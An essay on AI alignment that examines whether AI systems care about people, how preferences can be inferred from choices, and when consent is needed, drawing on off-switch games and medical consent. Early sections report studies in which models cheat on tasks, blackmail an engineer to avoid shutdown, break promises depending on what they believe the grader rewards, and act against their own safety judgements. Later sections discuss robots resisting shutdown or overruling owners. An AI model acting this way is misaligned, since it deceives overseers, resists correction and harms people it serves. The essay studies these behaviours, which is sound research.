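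The setting also affected how often the models cheated. In two nearly identical tasks, the agent had to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold. The models cheated in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. An agent that cared about the people who might rely on false results would have little reason to treat the two tasks so differently.

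*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) looks inside models for the missing connection between judgement and action. The models faced the same scenarios either as a safety judgement, where they had to allow or block an action, or as a choice between actions. Some models judged that an action should be blocked and still preferred it. Changing a model's internal states could easily reverse its safety judgement but had only a small and unreliable effect on the action it preferred. Interventions designed to change the action itself worked much better. In these models, the judgement seems to be only a weak cause of the behaviour.

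### Teaching the reasons

If later training decides whether a model acts on what it knows, the obvious remedy is better training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this remedy at Anthropic after the company's Claude 4 models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system could avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. One model wrote in its reasoning that this might be blackmail, then put its assigned goal first.

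Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about values | 30 million | About 3% |
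| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second row, every example showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation very like the test, yet the model barely improved. It did much better when the examples included good reasons for the decision.

Training on conversations in which a human faced the dilemma and the AI only helped them think it through worked just as well with far less text, although these conversations were nothing like the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

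Direct practice on the temptations also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, while the model trained on advice did best in them. Direct practice was the training that most resembled the test, and it had partly taught the model to pass that test. Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, also generalised, and reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in another experiment. This improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

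These results give some concrete support to Chai and Railton's proposal for an AI upbringing. They also fit alignment by default, since a small amount of good advice could connect a model's conduct to moral concepts it already had but could hardly teach it ethics from nothing. But the model may have learned which character to play without coming to care about people. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

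Kutasov and colleagues mostly tested small and medium-sized models, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found plenty of training that didn't generalize. But their successes are probably better evidence of what good training can achieve than of what training usually achieves.

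### Siding with the grader

Even training that carries over to new situations could teach a model to pursue approval. If the process that scores its answers in training rewards honesty, a model whose goal is honesty and one whose goal is a high score will both tell the truth, so their behaviour won't reveal the difference.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed.

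Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

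The late version could look very trustworthy. An evaluator who tested only the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. The promise and the supervisor were the same in both cases, but the model's honesty depended heavily on its belief about scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes a similar pattern in a second test, where a model could falsify reports to regulators.

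More training on graded tasks was making o3 more sensitive to its grader, which makes the worry that alignment by default would produce an approval-seeking model much more concrete. OpenAI didn't release these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may not remove the problem, since a model that pursues approval can learn what the safety graders reward. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards either.

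### What would concern look like?

Suppose a household robot leaves the jar alone. To find out whether it did so for the owner's sake, we could change its beliefs about who will check its work. If it cares about the owner, its behavior shouldn't change much. The late version of o3 would do badly on this kind of test.

We could also keep the rules and rewards the same and change what is at stake for the owner. If the robot learns that a dead parent made the jam, it should become more careful even though its instructions about expired food haven't changed. Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar test, using written approval rules that would harm an absent third party if followed. In the original scenarios, asking OLMo-3 to think before acting had brought its conduct closer to its own moral judgement. In the new ones, thinking still moved it towards the rule, despite the harm. So at least some of the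 apparent conscience in the original scenarios was respect for written rules.

A robot that cares about its owner should also prefer to help the owner rather than stop noticing that the owner needs help. In the version with expressions, Yoshida and Man's coupled Possessor doesn't quite pass this test, because its reward depends on its own estimate of the Partner's energy. It had to provide food because it couldn't tamper with that estimate. A more capable robot could change its estimate without helping, by turning down its microphone.

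A robot that passed all these tests would have concern in the functional sense that Railton describes, though Véliz could still deny that it was a moral agent. But a capable robot that was only acting concerned might recognise the tests. Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs through training partly because models can become suspicious when a prompt tells them what the grader wants. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model that understands people better is also better at working out what its evaluators hope to see, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of concern.

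Researchers could rely less on behaviour by looking inside the model for the causes of a decision. If a system cares about others, changing its internal judgement that someone will be hurt should change what it does, but *Says Block, Still Acts* shows that this connection can be weak. A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to those causes than its internal workings. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as one reason to develop ways to monitor what happens inside models.

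## Whether people's choices show their interests

A robot that cared about its owner would still have to find out what was good for the owner. The easiest evidence to collect is what the owner chooses, but people often fail to get what they want, so their choices may not show their preferences. What they want may also be bad for them.

### The woman who may hate cake

Alice picks cake over fruit 73% of the time, so she seems to like cake. In the noisy-choice model, her odds of picking cake depend only on $\beta$, which measures how reliably she picks the better option, multiplied by the difference in reward. If $\beta$ is 1 and cake is worth 1 unit more to her than fruit, the odds are

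$$\exp(1 \times 1) = \exp\big((-1) \times (-1)\big) \approx 2.7.$$

The expression in the middle describes a different woman. She prefers fruit by 1 unit, but her $\beta$ is −1, so she tends to pick whatever she likes less. She also picks cake 73% of the time. Reversing the sign of $\beta$ and of every reward leaves the model's predictions the same for every choice Alice could face, so a robot couldn't find out which woman she is by watching her choose, however long it watched.

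Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. They also give the robot a huge advantage, by assuming it already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. If $\pi$ is this complete pattern of behaviour, the robot has to find a pair for which

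$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Every reward function belongs to some pair that passes this test, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces $\pi$ anyway. So without some assumption about the planner, the robot learns nothing about what the person wants. Whatever it then does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

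Scientists also have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether a robot could do the same. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Here are four explanations of Alice's lunches.

| Explanation | What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
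| Sensible | Cake, somewhat more than fruit | Fairly reliably |
| Reversed | Fruit, somewhat more than cake | She tends to pick what she likes less |
| Empty | Nothing | She just does what she does |
| Circular | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |

The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. A programmer can turn either into the other by adding two minus signs. A program that searches for the lowest score is also no longer than one that searches for the highest, so this part of the result seems solid.

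Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the empty and circular explanations are simpler than the sensible one, because they only have to describe Alice's behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to identify her mistakes, which can take a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this bias for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds.

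This second argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. The same reasoning would seem to show that simplicity is no help in physics, since someone could "explain" the universe with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people would accept that conclusion, because a few short laws may be the most compact way to generate the whole list. In the same way, Alice's real wants and habits may be the most compact way to generate her behaviour. Even then, the reversed explanation is about equally compact, so the robot can't use simplicity to decide whether to bring her cake.

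### What a machine would have to assume

People don't normally suspect their friends of trying to make themselves miserable. They also often agree about what someone wanted and where that person went wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that we share assumptions we didn't get from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and regard their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". If they are right, a machine would also need such assumptions to understand people as well as we understand each other.

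One easy assumption to supply is that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random. If the robot assumes this, $\beta$ must be positive, and the robot can rule out the possibility that Alice hates cake.

More ordinary mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose Alice eats lunch with colleagues who always order cake. She may prefer cake by 1 unit, or she may prefer fruit by half a unit and feel a pull of 1.5 units towards whatever the others order. Either way, cake comes out 1 unit ahead. The robot can test the two explanations by watching her eat with people who order fruit. She would still pick cake 73% of the time on the first explanation, but only 12% on the second.

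Suppose the answer is 12%. That would show that company affects her choice, but not whether she enjoys eating what her friends eat or gives in to social pressure. A robot ordering for her should get the cake in the first case and the fruit in the second. More observation could show when her friends influence her and how strongly, but someone would still have to decide whether to count that influence as part of what she wants or as a mistake.

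Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that a general assumption might help with such decisions, namely that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. For example, a habit may lead to a poor choice today but save a great deal of planning over a year. A machine that assumed this could infer someone's goal from a failed plan, and it would give more weight to choices that people had thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that one version, which treats our biases as well suited to our ancestors' environment, confuses what people want with what evolution selected for.

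Language models may offer a more practical solution, since they have probably learned many of the shared assumptions from what people write about each other. The theorem still applies, because writing is behaviour too, and a machine has to assume that people mostly mean what they write. But that assumption is much easier to build in than a complete theory of human error.

Looking inside Alice's head would not be enough for a machine to avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine her playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even better, and she decides to stay in. She may want his money and believe her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe his is. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she was relying on her cards or on Bob's manner, but we would first have to know which parts of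 the program represented the cards and which represented Bob, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain that way.

### Lonnie and the milk

A robot that knows exactly what someone wants may still harm them by providing it. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. He needs clear fluids, and milk would make him feel worse. A robot that studied his orders would correctly infer that he wanted milk and bring him the wrong drink.

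On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what he would want his actual self to want if he fully understood his condition and circumstances and reasoned without mistakes. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's essays, emphasises that on this account a person's good is relative to that person but still real. Another traveller might need something else, but the milk is bad for Lonnie whatever he thinks of it.

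The informed Lonnie has to choose for the actual Lonnie because their needs differ. The informed Lonnie already knows the language and doesn't need a phrase book, but he would want the actual Lonnie to carry one. A machine that considered only what a perfectly informed person would choose for himself would miss the actual Lonnie's need for the phrase book.

Lonnie can also learn from experience that water or clear soda does him more good than milk, as *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) explains. This suggests that choices are better evidence of interests when the results come quickly and people can tell what caused them. After a week of travelling, Lonnie's choice of drink may be quite a good guide to what he needs, but his choice of pension probably isn't, since he may not discover a mistake for thirty years.

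A machine with medical knowledge could use Railton's account by predicting what Lonnie would want if he knew what the machine knows. This works well for dehydration, because Lonnie already wants to feel better and is only wrong about how. It works less well when information would change what he wants for its own sake. Suppose that a thorough knowledge of opera would make the informed Lonnie want his actual self to go every week. Why should the actual Lonnie, who finds opera boring, care about that? Zhuang (2025) argues that for such basic interests, Railton's account either becomes circular or struggles to explain why the informed self's wishes have any authority over the person. Another problem, a practical one, is that nobody can ask the informed Lonnie whether the machine's prediction is correct.

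### Wants that fit the circumstances

People can want things that seem to go against their interests even when they are well informed. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum pointed out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Philosophers call such preferences "adaptive". A woman whose family would never let her study may stop wanting to, and a robot that watched her would see someone content to stay at home. Unlike Lonnie, she may already have the relevant information, such as what universities are like.

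Railton could reply that her informed self would also know how she lost interest in studying, and might resent it. But that self might not resent it, because it starts with the wants her upbringing gave her. A machine can't dismiss every preference that has adapted to circumstances, either. Someone who gives up hope of playing professional football and comes to love coaching children hasn't necessarily lost anything. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in preference from illegitimate ones.

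Machines can also cause such changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form many of their preferences through interaction. If so, a test that measures only whether a system satisfies people's preferences can't distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that has taught people to want what it supplies.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how a machine that is trying to serve someone could end up manipulating them. Suppose a robot can score 10 by cooking the varied meals that its owner seems to want. It could instead persuade him to want nothing but crackers, which are very easy to supply. The robot is 99% sure that this would be bad for him and would score only 5. But it gives a 1% chance to the view that whatever he ends up wanting is what is good for him, and on that view a lifetime of crackers scores 1,000. The expected score for manipulating him is

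$$0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 14.95,$$

so the robot would do it, although it is almost certain that he would be worse off.

### Choices as decisions

In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) objects on Kantian grounds to treating choices only as evidence of something else, as the discussion has so far. For Kant, people can act out of respect for moral law as well as to satisfy their inclinations, and this capacity is the basis of their rights. Someone may keep an inconvenient promise because she thinks she must, and a machine that recorded only a preference for keeping promises would misrepresent her motive.

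Wright's main example is a patient who knows a treatment would be best for her overall but refuses it because she is afraid of the pain. Wright thinks a machine built on Russell's principles might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, then force or manipulate her into having it. If she also had a strong preference against manipulation, the machine would treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian machine would assume that she wants to be well, but not that she has chosen the treatment. It would respect her refusal, then try to help her with her fear.

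Part of this criticism seems unfair. Wright says that on the economic view, the refusal has to be a mistake that better information would correct, but AI researchers' models can include people who know what is best and fail to do it. The rest of the criticism doesn't depend on this point. Even if a machine understood the patient's fear perfectly, it could still treat her refusal as data about her welfare, to weigh against other data. Wright thinks the refusal is also a decision she is entitled to make.

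### What people click and what they say they want

Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, provide the best large-scale evidence on how far choices and preferences can differ. Many treat a click or a long look as a sign that the user wants more of the same. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on Twitter over two weeks in February 2023.

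Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. For each user, the extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, without letting them see the tweets. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The latest tweets served as a baseline, because someone who follows a lot of angry people will see angry tweets under any system.

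The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers typically vary.

| Question | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
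| Wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, which suggested that they preferred the tweets it chose. When Milli and colleagues asked users, they preferred these tweets only very slightly overall, and liked the political ones less than those they would have seen without the algorithm. Engagement was therefore some evidence of what people wanted, but it was misleading about politics, where the algorithm favoured anger most strongly.

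If it is in people's interests to hear from those who disagree with them, then what they say they want isn't a reliable guide to their interests either. Milli and colleagues simulated using stated preferences by picking, from the roughly twenty tweets collected for each user, the ten that the user said they most wanted to see. The new selection was happier, less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side. The selection also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

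Milli and colleagues reduced this problem by ranking less hostile tweets higher when a user had rated tweets equally. That version contained much less hostile material without showing people more tweets from their own side. But it worked because the researchers had decided that hostility was bad, which they hadn't learned from the users' ratings.

The study has important limits. The simulation selected from only about twenty tweets per user, and the algorithm had already selected about half of those for engagement. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Milli and colleagues measured reactions at a single moment, so it is unclear whether the effects last.

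### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from problems like these that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. The first of their three main reasons is that people often have no preference between their options. Someone might have to choose between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country that offers security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either, and she may not regard them as equally good, since a slightly higher salary abroad wouldn't decide it for her. A utility function has to give each option a number, so it must rank one above the other or treat them as exactly equal.

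The second reason is that preferences depend on people's values and reasons. If a man picks one film over another, a machine can't tell what he would think of a third unless it knows whether he chose the first for its humour or its length. The third reason is that preferences change, and a machine that serves someone for years has to decide which of that person's preferences to serve.

Instead, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each system to follow standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. A good assistant isn't overconfident about what people want, and it helps them make hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It puts their values before their passing requests and refuses to harm others for them. With Lonnie, it would presumably explain that he was dehydrated,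 offer him water and let him decide.

They add that developers already do something like this. Companies that train language models on human ratings mostly ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally enjoy it. Although engineers call these ratings preferences, they are evidence about a standard.

This seems a better description of what developers do, and a better aim than giving people whatever they click on. But an assistant still has to read people correctly. To put Lonnie's values ahead of his requests, it must work out what those values are, largely from what he says and does, and the first gap then reappears. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose changing what an assistant should do with each user's preferences, but they accept that it would still have to learn them.

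*Positive Alignment* (2026) agrees that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences, and argues that those standards should help people flourish as well as prevent harm. This could justify a lot of interference, depending on who defines flourishing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts that preferences are only a proxy for values and norms, but points out that training captures them at one moment, while people and the world keep changing. A model trained on today's idea of a good assistant would have the same problem.

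*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) suggests that machines should learn what people reject instead of what they prefer. It argues that preferences are inexhaustible, while the things people rule out are finite, so a machine can eventually learn them. People do often find it easier to say what is wrong with a plan than to describe a perfect one. However, the unbroken-vase research started from the opposite observation, that the things a robot shouldn't do vastly outnumber the things it should. People also mostly reject what they have already seen, so a robot may throw out a keepsake before anyone has told it not to.

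### When people want different things

Suppose a robot knew exactly what was good for everyone in a house. It would still have to decide what to do when their interests conflicted. The standard proposal is to add them up, and the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support this. Suppose that each person's preferences fit a utility function, that the machine's do too, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. If they also agree about the facts, the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

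$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone with an equal chance of being any of the people involved would choose equal weights.

Equal weights don't help unless the machine can measure everyone's utility on the same scale, and people's choices don't reveal that scale. Suppose Alice wants music in the evening and Bob wants quiet. If the robot sets $\beta$ to 1 for both of them, their choices imply that music raises Alice's utility by 3 and lowers Bob's by 2. The total is +1, so the robot plays the music. But Bob's choices fit equally well with a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a loss of 4, which makes the total −1, and the robot should turn the music off. This ambiguity matters a great deal when the robot has to compare Bob with Alice, but it hardly mattered when the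 robot was serving only Bob, because doubling all his utilities doesn't change which option is best for him.

Some comparisons between people's interests are easy. If one person finds a mask slightly uncomfortable and another could become severely ill without it, the illness matters more. But we know this from our view of how much illness and discomfort matter, not from watching the two people make choices.

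Current training methods make such comparisons without much discussion. Developers usually pool the judgements of many raters, which amounts to an election where each option gets points for its place in each rater's ranking. A large majority who don't notice an insult can then outvote the few people it is aimed at. *Position* (2026) argues that this averages away serious disagreements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people a decision affects most, who also tend to know most about its effects, or giving some people a veto. For example, copyright holders could block a model from copying their stories even if most users would enjoy the copies.

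More generally, they want the people affected by each AI system to negotiate the standards it follows. They think people will find it easier to agree on rules than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. Where people can't agree, they can often use separate systems with little loss. Separate systems are a reasonable answer for two people who want different writing assistants, but less so for Alice and Bob, because they share a living room.

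The robot could copy the way the household already settles its disagreements. If it watched for a year and Bob gave way every evening, it could accurately predict that he would do so again. He might give way because he doesn't mind the music, because he has stopped hoping for quiet, or because he is afraid of Alice. Even if the robot found out the reason, it would still have to decide whether the arrangement was fair.

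## When knowing someone's interests can stand in for permission

Imagine a robot that has overcome all the difficulties discussed so far. It understands why a jar of old jam might matter, it cares about its owner, and it is nearly always right about what the owner would want. It still doesn't have permission to throw the jar out. Does it need permission, or is it enough to be right?

### What a question is worth

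One reason to ask is to avoid mistakes. Suppose that throwing the jar out is worth 10 to the owner if it is rubbish and −60 if it is a keepsake, while leaving it is worth 0 either way. The robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the jar is rubbish. If it acts without asking, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 60 = 3.$$

If it asks, it throws the jar out only when the owner agrees. Assuming the owner answers correctly, this is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, minus the time and bother of the question. Asking is therefore right if the time and bother amount to less than 6.

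Now suppose the robot predicts its owner better and is 99% sure that the jar is rubbish. Acting is worth 9.3 and asking is worth 9.9 minus the burden of the question, so the robot should ask only if that burden is less than 0.6. As long as acting is worth more than leaving the jar alone, the value of asking is the chance that the jar is a keepsake multiplied by the harm of losing it. Better prediction shrinks that chance and so makes asking seem pointless.

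For this jar, asking is probably still right at 99%, because the jam has been there for four years and waiting for the owner to come home does almost no harm. The stakes matter as much as the odds. If losing the keepsake were a loss of 600 to the owner instead of 60, the threshold at 99% would be back at 6.

But a robot can't ask permission for everything. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on when machines accept correction, describes a robot that checks with its owner before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. This robot would rarely do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless.

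### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses similar reasoning to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. In its assistance game, the robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

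Let $U$ be the value of the action to the human. If the human always decides correctly, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

The first term is what the robot would lose by never acting, and the second is what it would lose by always acting. For the jar at 90%, these are 9 and 6, so $\Delta$ is 6, the same as the threshold above. The robot accepts being stopped because it expects the human to stop it only when its plan is bad.

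A robot gains by waiting for the human's answer as long as it has some doubt, however slight, about what the human wants. If it has no doubt, it gains nothing by waiting, and it does better by acting if it thinks the human might answer wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. A responsible designer wouldn't give the toddler an easy way to stop the car.

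Adults make mistakes as well. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$. Ignoring any loss from the question itself, asking is then worth $9 - 15e$ when the robot is 90% confident and $9.9 - 10.5e$ when it is 99% confident. The less confident robot should ask unless it expects the owner to be wrong more than 40% of the time. For the more confident robot, the threshold is about 6%. So as the robot gets better at predicting, the owner must be more reliable for asking to be worthwhile.

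Designers could keep the robot listening by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on the game being played once and on the human's answers carrying no penalty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* drops these assumptions. In a game of 100 rounds, the robot proposes a bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot does better by staying on, because it has 99 rounds left to propose something good. The essay fixes this by letting the human reply "wait" as well as "shut down", so that an order to shut down means nothing else is worth trying. If answers carry a penalty, the robot will sometimes act without one, although it will still shut down when told to.

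The human may also lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that helps a woman delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

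| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't tell her which code it has, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth $(-1+5)/4 = 1$ on average. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. So even a perfectly rational human can be better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking her.

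The assistant could tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues show that if it can pass on everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision. But they also show that allowing limited communication can make the best assistant defer less. A household robot can easily describe a jar, but a system that monitors thousands of sensors may not have time to explain its reasons.

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether machines still defer to humans when they interact with other machines. Waiting for approval can put a machine at a disadvantage if a rival may act first, even if each machine would have waited when working alone.

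### When the owner says no

In these models, the owner's answer matters only as evidence. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the jar is rubbish and thinks the owner answers wrongly 10% of the time. It asks anyway, and the owner says no. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the jar is rubbish is now

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.1}{0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9} \approx 0.92.$$

The owner explicitly refuses, and the robot correctly updates its beliefs in response. Throwing it out is still worth about 4, so the robot overrules the owner and throws it out.

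Most people would think the refusal settled the matter. According to *Consent and Normativity*, philosophers and the public almost universally accept that valid consent can make an impermissible act permissible. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, calls giving consent the exercise of a "normative power". Owning something includes the power to let other people use it, and a power normally takes effect only when someone exercises it. The owner's permission doesn't exist just because the owner would have given it, just as a thirsty person isn't helped by water that would have been there in other circumstances.

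Enoch also discusses an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you could predict his answer perfectly, you would still have a reason to ask. Improving a robot's predictions can't remove this reason, because it doesn't come from the risk of a wrong prediction.

### Four kinds of consent

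People use the word "consent" for several different things, and only some of them are permission.

| Kind | What it is | With the jar |
|---|---|---|
| Express | A spoken, written or other direct agreement | The owner says "throw it out" |
| Implied | Conduct that amounts to agreeing | The owner drops the jar into the robot's rubbish bag |
| Presumed | Someone else's judgement that the person agrees or would agree | The robot decides that the owner won't mind |
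| Hypothetical | What the person would agree to in specified circumstances | The owner would agree if they knew the jam was mouldy |

Express and implied consent are both actual consent. The University of Nottingham's *Levels of Consent* gives the example of a patient who implies consent by rolling up a sleeve. It also mentions a form of presumed consent that the law can recognise where the risk of harm is small. For example, hospitals can assume that patients won't mind doctors training on their x-rays with the names removed. Throwing away someone's empty juice bottle at home is probably a similar case.

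Silence is harder to classify. *‘Take my kidneys but not my corneas’* discusses countries where people count as organ donors unless they opt out. A person's silence there could be evidence that they are willing to donate, or an act of permission. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998) accepts that silence can be consent, but only when the person has a clear choice and isn't coerced. An owner who knows that the robot empties the cupboard every Friday unless told otherwise may therefore give permission by saying nothing, but silence from an owner who hasn't read the robot's message isn't permission. The robot that messaged its user about a bottle and threw it away without waiting for a reply was relying on a presumption, though a harmless one.

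Knowing someone's interests can give a robot a reason to ask even when it seems to have permission, because an express "yes" may not be valid. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person must be competent, intend to consent, do so voluntarily and know the crucial facts, and what they agree to must itself be acceptable. An owner who tells a robot to "clear out the old jars" may have forgotten that a dead parent filled one of them. A robot that knows this should check before it obeys.

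### Patients who can't answer

Medicine has long faced this problem, because doctors often know better than their patients what would be good for them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains, doctors now need a patient's agreement even when the patient isn't an expert, and they reject Plato's view that a sick man should put himself in the physician's hands because the physician knows more. A doctor's greater knowledge is a reason to advise the patient, but it doesn't entitle the doctor to decide for them.

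If an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to live, most people would let the doctor proceed because she would have agreed to it. A common objection is that her wish to live is already a good enough reason to treat her, and that her hypothetical consent adds no further justification, since that wish is why she would have agreed.

Enoch replies with the case of an unconscious Christian Scientist who would have refused the transfusion on religious grounds. The doctor thinks her religion is mistaken, so its doctrines give the doctor no reason to withhold the transfusion. But the fact that she would have refused is a reason, because ignoring it would conflict with her deepest commitments.

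Enoch concludes that we value consent for two reasons. One is "non-alienation", the idea that people's lives should fit their deep commitments. The other is "sovereignty", or having the final say over certain things. In Enoch's example, a daughter won't pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments, but if he insists, the decision is his. An accurate prediction can help us avoid alienating someone, but if we act on it when they have decided otherwise, we don't respect their sovereignty.

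This explains why the conscious patient in Wright's example, who refuses a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, is so different from an unconscious patient with the same fear. If she doesn't identify with her fear, treating her while she is unconscious may fit her commitments well. But while she is awake, the decision is hers, however well a machine understands her fear. The same is true of the jar's owner, who is awake but not at home.

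In *Presumed consent*, Bernstein, LeBrun and colleagues (2017) say doctors may act without asking only if the patient is unable to consent, waiting is dangerous, and there is a consensus on the right treatment. They allow doctors to presume consent only if getting a better form of consent would take longer than it is safe to wait.

When someone's heart stops, there are only a few minutes to act, so doctors start treatment without looking for a relative first. An elderly patient with a broken hip can usually wait up to 36 hours for surgery. Doctors should use that time to treat any confusion that might be reversible and to look for someone who can decide on the patient's behalf. In one American case, a court held a surgeon liable for amputating a 14-year-old boy's mangled foot without consulting his parents, because there had been time to talk to them.

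Bernstein and colleagues discuss a suggestion that consensus should require at least 95% of people to want the treatment. They add that the harm to the other 5% must not outweigh the benefits. A robot that is 99% sure about the jar could pass this test, but it would fail the other two because the owner can answer and old jam isn't an emergency.

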